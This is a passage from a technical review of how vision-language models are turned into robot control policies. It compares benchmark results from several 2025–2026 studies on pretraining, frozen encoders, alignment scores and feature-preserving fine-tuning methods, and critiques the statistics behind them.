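*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned nine VLMs into robot policies by making the same additions to each. It placed one extra token after the image and instruction, and a small network converted that token's final activation into a chunk of actions. The additions made up less than 1 percent of the parameters. Every policy received one camera image and no joint readings, and training adjusted all the weights.

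One of the three benchmarks was Calvin, where a simulated arm attempts five tasks in a row. The policies were trained on three versions of the scene and scored on a fourth with different colours. The table shows six of the nine VLMs.

| VLM | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (tasks completed out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | LIBERO-Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
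| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| PaliGemma | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |

Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine models, did worst on Calvin and best on SimplerEnv. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a VLM's general ability poorly predicts how well it controls a robot. This holds for two of the benchmarks, but on Calvin, success rose with the VLM's question-answering scores.

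Some of the disorder is probably due to chance. Each SimplerEnv figure comes from 96 trials, so its standard error is roughly 4 points, and Zhang and colleagues report each model's best checkpoint.

The action module seems to matter less than the backbone, at least on Calvin. A version of π0, which adds a flow-matching expert to PaliGemma, completed 3.509 tasks on average, compared with 3.506 for PaliGemma with the small network.

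Zhang and colleagues also made seven variants of Qwen2.5-VL by giving it extra training before turning it into a policy. The training tasks included pointing at locations, judging sizes and distances, answering questions about robot recordings, and generating depth maps. The VLM often got much better at the task it practised, by about 20 percent for pointing and 60 percent for questions about robot recordings. But none of the variants beat the original VLM on Calvin. The variant whose training included general image questions came closest.

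This result is surprising if one expects robot models to need features for distance and position to act in the physical world, since learning those features earlier should help. The original VLM may already represent enough of this information, robot training may quickly create the features by itself, or question-answering may teach them in a form that the policy can't use. Success rates don't distinguish these possibilities.

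### Random weights against pretrained weights

Zhang and colleagues report that performance collapsed on Calvin and SimplerEnv without a pretrained VLM. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in more detail in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* by training the Qwen3-VL-4B architecture from random weights and from its pretrained weights, with two kinds of action module. RoboCasa, the hardest of their three benchmarks, requires a simulated humanoid to use both arms. All figures are success rates in percent.

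| Action module and starting weights | LIBERO-Long | SimplerEnv | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, random weights | 66.6 | 19.4 | 20.3 |
| Small network, pretrained VLM | 92.4 | 45.8 | 49.5 |
| Diffusion expert, random weights | 68.6 | 28.9 | 30.1 |
| Diffusion expert, pretrained VLM | 91.8 | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Pretraining adds between 22 and 29 points in every comparison. The gap is smaller with the diffusion expert on all three benchmarks, so a larger action module may partly compensate for the missing pretraining.

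The training recipe could account for some of the gap. Lin and colleagues used the same recipe for pretrained and random starting weights, but a network that starts from random weights often needs a higher learning rate and more training steps. Tuning the recipe separately for each would give a fairer estimate of what pretraining contributes.

Like Zhang and colleagues, they tried teaching the VLM extra skills first, and the effect depended on the benchmark. With the small network, training on the order and timing of events in videos raised success on LIBERO-Long by 4.0 points but lowered it on SimplerEnv by 7.6. The best combination was locating objects named in text and understanding scenes from a first-person view. Adding more skills made the results worse.

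They also found that training the VLM with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed, produced a better starting point than retraining every weight. Full retraining did more damage to weaker VLMs. They reasonably conclude that something in the original representation helps the robot learn to act, but the success rates don't identify what it is.

### The vision encoder has to keep learning

Zhang and colleagues then froze the vision encoder, so that the policy had to use the VLM's visual features exactly as it inherited them.

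| VLM | Calvin, encoder trained | Calvin, encoder frozen | SimplerEnv, encoder trained (%) | SimplerEnv, encoder frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 48.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 46.8 | 25.5 |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 0.50 | 55.3 | 13.3 |

Freezing the vision encoder roughly halved the two Qwen models' success rates on SimplerEnv and left PaliGemma almost unable to complete tasks on Calvin. Freezing the word embeddings, the vectors that represent input words, made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues infer that language is less of a bottleneck than vision. But they didn't freeze the language model's layers, where most of the processing happens, so the experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion.

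Zhang and colleagues tested whether the inherited visual features fail only because simulated images look unlike photographs. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot actions as tokens, using real images from BridgeData V2, then froze its encoder and built a policy as before. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6 to 45.7 percent when the encoder had been updated during this extra training, but was 28.0 percent when only the language model had been updated. They conclude that web pretraining leaves out visual details that control requires.

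The encoder learned something useful from real robot images, and it carried over to simulation. The encoder might have learned about motor control, or it might only have adapted to images of tabletops with a robot arm in view. Training the encoder on captions for the same images would show how much of the gain depends on actions.

Freezing the vision encoder isn't always so harmful. MolmoBot controls real robots with a frozen encoder, perhaps because its much larger set of demonstrations helped the other layers adapt to fixed visual features.

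In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a policy, CoRP, without a VLM. It has 48.9 million parameters and combines a small DINOv2 vision encoder, a tiny language encoder and a one-layer flow-matching module. CoRP succeeded on 97.0 percent of LIBERO trials, about the same as π0.5 (96.9) and OpenVLA-OFT (97.1), which are at least 60 times larger. They then changed only the vision encoder.

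| Vision encoder | LIBERO success (%) |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, trained further | 97.0 |
| DINOv2, frozen | about 77 |
| Same transformer, random starting weights | 78.1 |
| ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet labels, trained further | 74.5 |

Freezing the pretrained features worked no better than learning visual features from scratch. Pretraining helped only when the features were then fine-tuned. This fits the results with Qwen and PaliGemma, and means a successful policy's visual features are partly inherited and partly learned from robot data.

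The kind of pretraining seems to matter too. Chen and colleagues tested two architectures, each with pretrained and random weights, and report that DINOv2 beat every other variant by at least 14.9 points. The two other variants in the table trail by more than that, so the fourth, a ResNet-34 with random weights, apparently scored about 82 percent. If so, pretraining on ImageNet labels made that network worse. All of these policies used a single training seed, so the smaller differences might not hold up.

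Because DINOv2 learned from images alone, CoRP shows that a robot policy can match a large VLA on LIBERO without vision-language pretraining.

### Comparing what a model sees with how the arm moves

*VLM4VLA* leaves open why some VLMs make better robot policies than others. In October 2026, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, proposed that a good backbone treats two scenes as similar when they call for similar movements. Their score extends the test behind the Platonic representation hypothesis from pairs of networks to a network and a robot's recorded motion. It requires no training:

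1. Take 6,000 episodes from DROID, and pick one random camera frame from each, along with the instruction.
2. Run the model on each frame and instruction, and average its activations into one vector per episode. For each episode, list the ten others with the most similar vectors.
3. Take the arm's recorded trajectory over the next $h$ time steps. For each episode, list the ten others with the most similar trajectories.
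4. Count how many episodes appear on both lists.

The basic score is the average share of each list that matches, as in the neighbour overlap between two networks. If two of the ten names match for every episode, the score is 0.2, and unrelated lists would score about 0.0017. The published scores use a centred and weighted version of this count, so they can't be read as percentages.

To compare trajectories, Xie and colleagues add up three differences between one moment of the first and one moment of the second:

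$$c = \lVert p-p'\rVert + \theta + |g-g'|$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the gripper's positions in metres, $\theta$ is the angle in radians between its orientations, and $g$ and $g'$ are how far it is closed. Dynamic time warping chooses which moments to pair, so that the same movement at two speeds counts as similar.

Across 12 VLAs, the score correlated with success on SimplerEnv at $r = 0.717$ (95 percent interval 0.436 to 0.912). Xie and colleagues also scored eight of the VLMs from *VLM4VLA* before any robot training. These scores correlated with the success of the later robot policies at 0.681 (one-tailed p = 0.031), while question-answering scores had a correlation of −0.154.

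The alignment score also fits the frozen-encoder result. Of two policies built from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the one with a frozen encoder had a 41 percent lower alignment score and a 40 percent lower success rate. Xie and colleagues say that freezing prevents the gain in alignment that training normally brings, but their per-model scores suggest that training with a frozen encoder actually lowered alignment. At seven time steps, the original VLM scored 0.0188, the frozen policy 0.0144 and the fully trained policy 0.0245.

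Robot training doesn't always raise alignment. A version of π0 trained on BridgeData scored 0.0174, lower than the 0.0191 of PaliGemma, the VLM it comes from. The 12 VLAs average 37 percent higher than the eight VLMs, but the two groups contain different backbones.

### How much can eight or twelve models show?

Eight VLMs are too few for a precise correlation. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent interval for 0.681 runs from about −0.05 to 0.94, and the interval for −0.154 runs from about −0.77 to 0.62. Question-answering scores could therefore still be moderately correlated with success. The success rates are also noisy, since they range only from 46.8 to 60.4 percent and each has a standard error of about 4 points.

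Small changes in method also change the result a lot. The 0.681 correlation uses trajectories of three time steps and activations from the end of the language model. Xie and colleagues also list each VLM's scores at seven steps. Correlating those scores with the same success rates gives about 0.38 at the end of the language model and about 0.93 at the output of the vision encoder. The 0.93 correlation fits the idea that vision is the bottleneck, but with eight models and several layers to choose from, it could easily be a coincidence.

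The 12 VLAs are a stronger sample, but they are not independent. Five come from one project, StarVLA, and three are different sizes of the same model. Without the StarVLA models, the correlation falls to 0.526 and is no longer significant. Across five policies on real robots, the correlation was 0.429 with trajectories of seven steps, the length chosen in advance, and 0.831 with trajectories of 110 steps.

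As a check, Xie and colleagues scored three two-armed policies on recordings of a two-armed robot and again on DROID, which has one arm. The score's correlation with success dropped from 0.999 to 0.246, but neither figure is strong evidence because three points can fall near a line by chance. The 12 VLAs provide better evidence. All were tested in simulation with a WidowX arm, and recordings of a WidowX and of DROID's Franka arm predicted their success almost equally well, so the score doesn't depend on the joints or reach of one particular arm.

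The score may not measure what its name suggests. DROID records 15 steps per second, so seven steps last about half a second, during which the arm barely moves. The correlation is still 0.692 when the "trajectory" is a single step, which is just one pose. A model could therefore score well by representing where the arm is, which the camera shows, without representing what the arm should do next. The formula also gives the difference between an open and a closed gripper the same weight as a metre of distance. Leaving out position raised the correlation slightly, to 0.745.

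Shared recording conditions could also contribute to the alignment, because two DROID episodes from the same laboratory may look alike and involve similar movements. Excluding neighbours from the same laboratory would show whether the alignment holds across laboratories.

Even taken at face value, the correlation is not evidence that successful robot models share features, because the score compares each model with recorded movements, not with other models. Alignment is also low for all of them (no VLA scored above 0.037 at seven steps), so two equally aligned models could easily represent the same scenes differently.

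Their results also suggest that inherited features matter most when robot data is scarce. Across 14 frozen vision encoders from an earlier benchmark, alignment predicted success at 0.677 when policies learned from very few demonstrations, but at only 0.236 with the largest number. With enough robot data, a policy can apparently make up for a worse starting representation.

### Removing layers before fine-tuning

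*Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) tests how much of a trained robot model is needed. Its method runs π0 or GR00T N1.5 once on sample data and uses CKA, a similarity measure, to compare each layer's activations with those of the next. Where several layers in a row have nearly the same activations, it keeps the first and deletes some of the rest. It then fine-tunes the remaining layers. This removed up to half the layers in both the backbone and the action module, and the smaller models succeeded at least as often as the full model. With only 10 percent of the LIBERO data, removing layers raised success from 77.7 to 84.6 percent.

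So a robot model can lose many of the layers it inherited from its VLM and still learn a familiar kind of task. The deleted layers may still have held something from the VLM, because CKA can miss small features and LIBERO doesn't test most of what a VLM knows. Both models had also finished robot pretraining before the deletion, so we can't tell from these results whether robot pretraining needed those layers. Running the cube-placing questions before and after the deletion would test whether the model loses its knowledge of traffic signs or celebrities along with the layers.

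### Starting from a video model instead

A world action model predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. Many start from a network that generates video. If these video-based models perform as well as VLAs, vision-language pretraining may be only one of several good starting points.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) compared four world action models with three VLAs on LIBERO. The world action models succeeded in 95.3 to 98.0 percent of trials. Among the VLAs, π0.5 reached 96.6 percent, X-VLA 95.8 percent, and π0 only 66.9 percent. Chen and colleagues list 94.1 percent for π0, so the choice of checkpoint can matter more than the type of model.

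The world action models generally moved more smoothly than the VLAs, and some disturbed non-target objects far less. Cosmos Policy shifted these objects by 0.011 on average, compared with 0.211 for π0.5. However, FastWAM, which predicts the future only during training, shifted them by 0.212, no better than the VLAs.

Chen and colleagues collected published results on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark with 50 two-armed tasks, where the gap in success is wider:

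| Policy | Starting point | Success, standard scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Motus | video model and a vision-language module | 88.7 |
| GigaWorld-Policy | video model | 86.4 |
| Motus without pretraining | none | 77.6 |
| CoRP | DINOv2 and a small text encoder | 75.8 |
| X-VLA | VLM | 72.9 |
| π0.5 | VLM | 43.0 |

Pretraining added 11 points to Motus, but even without it Motus did better than either VLA. These policies differ in size, data and training as well as in their starting weights, and the numbers come from several papers, so we can't conclude that video is a better source of features than images and text. But the results do make it hard to argue that vision-language pretraining is necessary for these tasks.

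VLM pretraining may still offer a unique advantage in understanding unfamiliar instructions, as RT-2's success with new icons and numbers suggests, but neither benchmark tests this. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction from CoRP, success on RoboTwin rose slightly because the scene already made the task clear. RoboTwin therefore can't show whether a VLM's knowledge of language helps. A fair comparison would train a video-pretrained policy and a VLA on the same robot data, then test both on instructions that neither had practised.

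### A better policy is not evidence of shared features

Pretraining can improve a policy without passing on any particular feature. Pretrained weights have sizes and correlations that make a deep network easier to train, and part of the benefit may come from this alone. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer could test this, because it keeps their overall distribution but destroys the features they encode. If a policy trained from shuffled weights did nearly as well as one trained from intact weights, inherited features would explain little of the gain.

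A policy trained from scratch might perform worse and still develop the same features for contact and gripper position, though less precisely or only after more data. The 22 to 29 point difference that Lin and colleagues measured could occur whether the two policies share almost all of their internal features or almost none.

Settling whether robot policies inherit their features requires comparing the internal features of a pretrained policy with those of a matched policy trained from scratch, and no published study appears to have done so. Shi and colleagues compare successive stages of a pretrained model. *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025) compares which parts of an image a VLM and the robot models built from it attend to when an instruction describes an emoji. Lin and colleagues teach backbones various skills, then probe the frozen backbones to compare those skills. Mai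 and colleagues train a separate sparse autoencoder for each policy and sort its features into memorized, reactive and predictive ones, but two policies with the same share of predictive features could still have no individual feature in common.

The necessary pairs of policies already exist. Lin and colleagues have them for Qwen3-VL-4B, and the study of forgetting in π0 includes a version trained from scratch. CoRP may be the easiest place to begin, because it is small enough to retrain many times. Its randomly initialized version succeeds in 78.1 percent of LIBERO trials, against 97.0 percent for the pretrained version. Researchers would first need to close that gap with more demonstrations, or compare only tasks that both versions complete reliably. They could then look for the features that recur in larger models, such as contact and the separate codes for near and far distances. CoRP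 has no VLM, so these tests wouldn't directly show what policies inherit from one, but they could show which features appear without visual pretraining.

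## Can inherited features be preserved, and does that help the robot?

If inherited features help a robot model, protecting them during robot training should improve it further. Several groups have built training methods on this idea, and their results are also evidence about inheritance. A higher success rate doesn't show that the features survived, so the most informative studies also measure which features remain in the backbone after training.

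Freezing a backbone protects its pretrained features but can leave the robot unable to do its tasks. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) reports 0 percent success with a frozen PaliGemma backbone, because web pretraining didn't give it the features those tasks require. The methods below let the backbone change but try to limit the damage to its pretrained features.

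### Blocking gradients from a new action expert

Driess and colleagues, at Physical Intelligence, suspected that π0's action expert harms the backbone it depends on. The two parts meet in the attention layers, where each action token takes in a weighted sum of vectors called values. Some of these come from the backbone ($V_b$) and some from the expert ($V_a$):

$$E_a = P_{ab}V_b + P_{aa}V_a$$

Here $P_{ab}$ and $P_{aa}$ hold the attention weights. During training, the error in the predicted action sends a gradient back to the backbone's values:

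$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V_b} = P_{ab}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E_a}$$

The last factor depends on the expert's later layers, which start from random weights. Early in training, the gradient therefore changes the backbone but carries little useful information about how the backbone should change.

Knowledge insulation replaces $V_b$ with $\mathrm{sg}(V_b)$, and does the same for the vectors that determine the attention weights on the backbone's tokens. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ leaves a number unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when calculating gradients. The expert can still use everything the backbone computes, but its errors no longer alter the backbone.

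The backbone then needs another way to learn about control. Driess and colleagues train it to predict actions as compressed tokens alongside image-and-text tasks, as in π0.5's first stage, but they train the expert at the same time. The compressed and continuous versions of an action can't attend to each other, so neither prediction can copy the other. When the robot runs, only the expert generates actions.

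π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. The new method also followed instructions better than π0. On the DROID setup the advantage was unclear, with scores of 0.55 for the new method and 0.49 for π0, each with an uncertainty of 0.09.

Removing only the stop-gradient is the most direct test of insulation. Without it, the robot had trouble following instructions when putting household items in a drawer, but it followed them well at the table as long as the training mixture included web data. Web data therefore seems able to provide some of the same benefit as the stop-gradient.

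Driess and colleagues didn't compare the backbone's features with PaliGemma's, so the name "knowledge insulation" is an interpretation. Training on compressed actions still changes the backbone, and the faster training suggests that these actions simply teach control more efficiently. To test whether the expert's random initial weights cause the damage, researchers could train a new expert on a frozen backbone until the expert works moderately well, then let its gradients reach the backbone. If instruction-following stayed good, the random weights would be the likely cause.

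### When web data helps

Co-training on robot and vision-language data protects inherited features because the model still needs them for the vision-language tasks. If training on robot data degrades a feature for recognizing animals, training on a question about a giraffe can help restore it. RT-2 benefited from co-training, especially in its larger version.

In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that co-training works better when robot actions and ordinary answers share a format. They write a movement of 0.0312 as the characters "0", ".", "0", "3", "1" and "2", which the language model already knows. Half of every training batch comes from robot demonstrations and half from image-and-text data. They also freeze one of OpenVLA's two vision encoders and train the other, so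 the model has both original and adapted features.

The table shows average success in percent on four SimplerEnv tasks for versions of OpenVLA trained from its VLM. The changed scenes have new backgrounds, lighting, textures, distracting objects and camera positions.

| Training | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.0 | 52.4 |
| One encoder frozen | 55.6 | |
| Actions as digits | 50.3 | |
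| Co-training | 51.1 | |
| Digits and co-training | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| All three | 78.5 | 76.6 |

Writing actions as digits and co-training together account for nearly all of the gain. With both in place, the frozen encoder adds 0.3 points in familiar scenes and 3.5 in changed ones. It may help more with language. When Grover and colleagues reworded the instruction to pick up a can, success fell from 78 to 63 percent without the frozen encoder and from 90 to 85 percent with it. On another task, rewording did not reduce either model's success.

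The standard model is a strange baseline because it did better in changed scenes than in familiar ones. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that standard training overfits to familiar backgrounds, and it makes the 43-point gain in familiar scenes look too large.

Co-training on web data doesn't help in every setting. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, combined it with knowledge insulation in VLA-Adapter, a robot model with a language model of only 0.5 billion parameters. Average success on LIBERO-PRO fell from 61.0 percent with standard training to 48.5 percent. They suggest that training on general questions about images competes with learning the details of a task. They used their own reimplementation and a short training run on one benchmark's demonstrations, so the result doesn't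 contradict those from Physical Intelligence's much larger robot dataset.

### Writing actions as language

In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) go further than Grover and colleagues and do without co-training. Their method, VLM2VLA, rewrites robot demonstrations as text so that robot training resembles what the VLM has already learned. Small weight updates should then be enough.

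The small updates use LoRA, whose correction to each frozen weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so training adjusts only about 131,000 numbers, which is less than 1 percent of 16.8 million.

Suppose the next action is to move the gripper forward by 4.2 centimetres, in a range from −5 to +5:

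| Method | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Bin tokens, as in OpenVLA | one rarely used token, reassigned to mean bin 235 |
| VLM2VLA | ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters" |
| VLM2VLA's control | the same numbers, with rare tokens in place of the digits |

Before writing the numbers, VLM2VLA names the current subtask and describes the movement in rough terms, such as down and slightly to the right. In practice, it writes the numbers as lists that cover only changes of position. Google's Gemini 2.5 divided the original demonstrations into subtasks and labelled them. While the robot is working, a Gemini model also decides whether to repeat a subtask or go on to the next.

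In *From Vision-Language Models to Robot Control*, Hancock and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, a VLM, to control a robot and found that it kept more than 85 percent of its performance on visual question answering tests. The fine-tuned model was about as good as OpenVLA and a related model at ordinary pick-and-place tasks. When told to pick up the item above Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon character, it succeeded 60 percent of the time, while the other robot models scored near zero.

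The control with rare tokens is a fairer comparison than OpenVLA, which has a smaller and older backbone. The control used the same VLM, demonstrations and LoRA training as the model it was compared with, but succeeded about half as often on the Ash Ketchum task. With 30 trials per model, the difference of roughly 30 points is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. The two models did about equally well on simple tasks.

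This is strong evidence that web knowledge can guide a robot's choice of object. The robot demonstrations covered household manipulation tasks and are very unlikely to have taught the model who Ash Ketchum is. The result also fits the Greek experiment, where knowledge stayed in the VLM but needed a working connection to the actions. Hancock and colleagues also cite as evidence that Gemma already assigns far higher probability to actions written in words than to actions written in rare tokens, but this is true almost by definition, because they chose the tokens for being improbable.

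LoRA doesn't preserve features by itself. Dalal and colleagues used it for their standard training too, and within 10,000 steps the VLM lost 94 percent of its accuracy on GQA, a test of answering questions about images. Small changes to each weight matrix can add up to a large change in the activations.

### Limiting how far each module moves

In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly limit changes to the weights, with a different limit for each part of the model. They first froze one part at a time in MiniVLA-OFT, a small relative of OpenVLA-OFT, and trained the rest on SimplerEnv's tasks, starting from a VLM. The last two rows of the table show results with nothing frozen. All figures are success rates in percent.

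| Restriction | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar scenes and objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2 frozen | 30.5 | 33.6 |
| SigLIP frozen | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| Both encoders frozen | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| Language layers frozen | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Same limit on every module | 26.5 | 13.6 |
| MAPS | 30.0 | 35.8 |

The language layers clearly have to change. MAPS therefore holds DINOv2 most tightly, SigLIP a little less, and the language layers least. If the modules are numbered from 1 to $n$ in that order, the strength of the limit on module $k$ is

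$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{n-1}\right)$$

At each training step, MAPS checks whether the gradient points back towards the pretrained weights, a sign that earlier steps may have gone too far. If it does, and the module has just moved farther from those weights, MAPS undoes a fraction $\lambda_k$ of the increase in distance. For example, if the distance grew from 10 to 11 and $\lambda_k$ is 0.5, MAPS moves the module back to a distance of 10.5.

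MAPS did much better in unfamiliar conditions than applying the same limit to every module, so the choice of modules matters. But simply freezing DINOv2 did almost as well, and the 2.2-point difference could easily be chance. The gains vary across models. In unfamiliar conditions, MAPS added 8.4 points to OpenVLA-OFT and 1.5 to MiniVLA-VQ, a version that outputs actions as tokens. On MiniVLA-VQ, it raised success at stacking cubes by 34 points but lowered success at moving an eggplant by 38.

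Huang and colleagues also trained a real Franka arm on 600 demonstrations of four tasks. MAPS raised success from 40.0 to 72.5 percent on the trained tasks and from 22.5 to 52.5 percent on variants with different objects or positions. Huang and colleagues attribute the large gain on the trained tasks mainly to overfitting in the standard model, an explanation that could hold even if the preserved features had no special value.

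### Anchoring the activations

Limiting the weights protects features only indirectly. Dalal and colleagues instead constrain the activations, using a frozen copy of the VLM that runs beside the robot model during training. At each layer $\ell$ they penalize differences between the two models' activations for the same images and text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \overline{\big(H_\ell^{\text{robot}} - H_\ell^{\text{VLM}}\big)^2}$$

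The bar denotes an average over tokens and coordinates. Anchor VLA is the model trained with this penalty. The full method, Anchor-Align, adds a task in which the backbone predicts a word for the direction of each recorded movement, such as "left" or "up".

Dalal and colleagues report success rates in percent, along with the CKA between each robot model and its VLM, calculated on text tokens. LIBERO-PRO rewords instructions and replaces or moves objects, while LIBERO-Plus also changes conditions such as lighting, camera position and image noise.

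| Training | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus | CKA with the VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.0 | 85.1 | 0.34 in the last layer |
| Backbone frozen | 43.1 | 59.9 | 1, by design |
| LoRA rank halved | 60.0 | 80.4 | |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 55.8 | 71.3 | |
| Weight decay on the LoRA matrices | 62.4 | 85.6 | |
| MAPS, reimplemented | 64.9 | 86.3 | |
| Anchor VLA | 68.1 | 87.3 | 0.95 on average |
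| Anchor-Align | 71.9 | 90.3 | 0.91 |

Anchor VLA's training loss directly rewards high CKA, so the high score is expected. The finding is that success rose along with it. The contrast between 0.34 and 0.95 is exaggerated, because one number comes from the layer that changed most and the other is an average over layers. Neither number has a baseline from shuffled inputs.

High similarity to the VLM is not enough for success. The frozen backbone is identical to its VLM and did worst on both benchmarks. The co-trained model with knowledge insulation also stayed close to the VLM, according to Dalal and colleagues, but its activations gained little information about actions.

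Dalal and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer to identify which of six directions the arm would move in. They trained it on one LIBERO suite, then tested it on that familiar suite and on an unfamiliar one. On the familiar suite, the probe scored 86.0 percent after standard training and 70.7 percent after anchoring. On the unfamiliar suite, it scored 21.4 percent after standard training and 28.5 percent after anchoring. The standard model had learned a code for direction that worked well only on the familiar suite. Anchoring made the code less precise but somewhat more general, although both scores on the unfamiliar suite are low.

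In another test, Dalal and colleagues kept the anchoring but mislabeled the six directions, so that "forward" became "right", for example. Success on LIBERO-PRO was 61.4 percent, compared with 68.1 percent for anchoring alone with the right words. Unrelated words such as "purple" gave 63.3 percent. The wrong words were just as predictable as the right ones, so the difference suggests that the meanings the VLM had already learned affect what the robot model learns about movement.

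### A teacher from outside the family

Anchor VLA pulls the robot model towards the pretrained vision-language model it was built from. *Don't Blind Your VLA* pulls it towards a separate vision model, called the teacher, and cites the Platonic representation hypothesis as the reason. If capable vision models converge on the same structure, any good one can serve as the teacher.

The method takes the activation $h_j$ for each image patch from a middle layer of OpenVLA. A small fixed network $P$, the projector, maps it to the size of the teacher's vector $z_j$ for the same patch. The extra loss rewards a high cosine similarity between the two:

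$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(P(h_j),\, z_j\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of patches. Setting $\lambda = 0.2$ worked best. Training the projector gave worse results, probably because it could then reduce the loss without any change in OpenVLA.

The researchers fine-tuned the released OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations and compared four teachers. The table shows the success rate, in percent, under three kinds of change. The first row is the average of the paper's separate results for ordinary fine-tuning.

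| Teacher | New objects and wording | New textures and image noise | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 66 | 33 |
| C-RADIOv3 | 61 | 72 | 39 |
| DINOv2 | 57 | 69 | 37 |
| Theia | 56 | 67 | 36 |
| SigLIP | 54 | 65 | 35 |

C-RADIOv3 was the best teacher, although OpenVLA inherited none of its weights. OpenVLA did inherit weights from DINOv2 and SigLIP, so those two should have been the best teachers if the method worked only by retaining inherited features, yet SigLIP gave almost no benefit. C-RADIOv3 can help OpenVLA preserve only the structure that the two models share, so its success favours shared structure over mere retention as the explanation.

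The C-RADIOv3 result calls for caution because the model isn't independent of the family. The RADIO models are trained to imitate several existing vision models, including DINOv2. C-RADIOv3 may also just be a better teacher. After alignment with it, OpenVLA's visual features scored 82.1 percent on the ImageNet classification test, compared with 79.9 percent before fine-tuning. The model had therefore gained new visual information, which is neither retention nor evidence of convergence. C-RADIOv3's lead over DINOv2 was also statistically weak, with p-values of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.43.

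The gains didn't extend to most of the knowledge that VL-Think found missing. Alignment raised success with colours from 69 to 82 percent and with shapes from 40 to 48 percent, but success with traffic signs, weather icons and laundry symbols stayed about the same.

A more direct test of retention would take its teacher features from the middle layers of Prismatic, the vision-language model that OpenVLA was fine-tuned from. The loss acts on OpenVLA's middle layers, where visual and language information have already mixed, so neither DINOv2's features nor SigLIP's match what those layers originally contained.

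### How can an encoder both change and stay the same?

These gains seem to conflict with the evidence that vision encoders must keep learning. Freezing them helped in the MAPS experiments, but it badly hurt robot models built on Qwen and PaliGemma, and in *Don't Blind Your VLA* it left OpenVLA with success rates of 5 percent or less.

Part of the disagreement may come from the baselines. MiniVLA-OFT succeeded only 13.5 percent of the time with nothing frozen, so standard training had evidently gone wrong. Almost any restriction on the vision encoders improved its success rate, but freezing one encoder worked much better than freezing both. A model with two encoders can keep the original features in one and adapt the other, as in Grover and colleagues' design. PaliGemma has only one encoder, so freezing it leaves none to adapt.

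The results are also consistent with each other if robots need to gain new visual features more than they need to lose old ones. Because CKA can miss small features, a backbone can score 0.95 and still have gained new features for control. Anchor VLA seems to have gained some, since the probe for movement direction reached 70.7 percent on its activations in familiar scenes, compared with 43.8 percent on the frozen VLM's.

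### Universal features or less overfitting?

Preservation could help by limiting memorization, even if the inherited features aren't universal. A model with billions of parameters can easily memorize a few hundred demonstrations, and any penalty for moving away from the starting weights makes this harder. Huang and colleagues' real-robot results fit this explanation, as do Anchor-Align's gains on LIBERO-Plus. Those gains were largest for new background textures (8.9 points) and image noise (7.4 points), and much smaller for rewritten instructions (2.1 points).

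However, Anchor VLA beat the general-purpose restrictions in the table above. If it helped only by reducing overfitting, weight decay or a smaller LoRA rank should have done about as well. But Dalal and colleagues tried only one setting of each restriction, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth without training for longer probably left the model undertrained. A fair comparison would tune all the methods until they fit the demonstrations equally well, then compare their success in new conditions.

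The Ash Ketchum result is harder to explain by reduced overfitting alone, because a robot can't identify a character it has never learned about. But knowledge of the character need not be universal, since Gemma might represent him differently from every other VLM and still guide the robot to the right object.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing what the robot model is anchored to while keeping the anchoring strength constant. For each explanation, the table gives the gain expected if it alone is correct.

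| Anchor the robot model to | Less overfitting | Knowledge specific to its VLM | Features that VLMs share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own VLM | gain | gain | gain |
| An equally capable VLM from another family | gain | little or none | gain |
| A network with random weights | gain | none | none |
| Only the directions its VLM shares with other VLMs | partial gain | little or none | most of the gain |
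| Only the directions unique to its VLM | partial gain | most of the gain | little or none |

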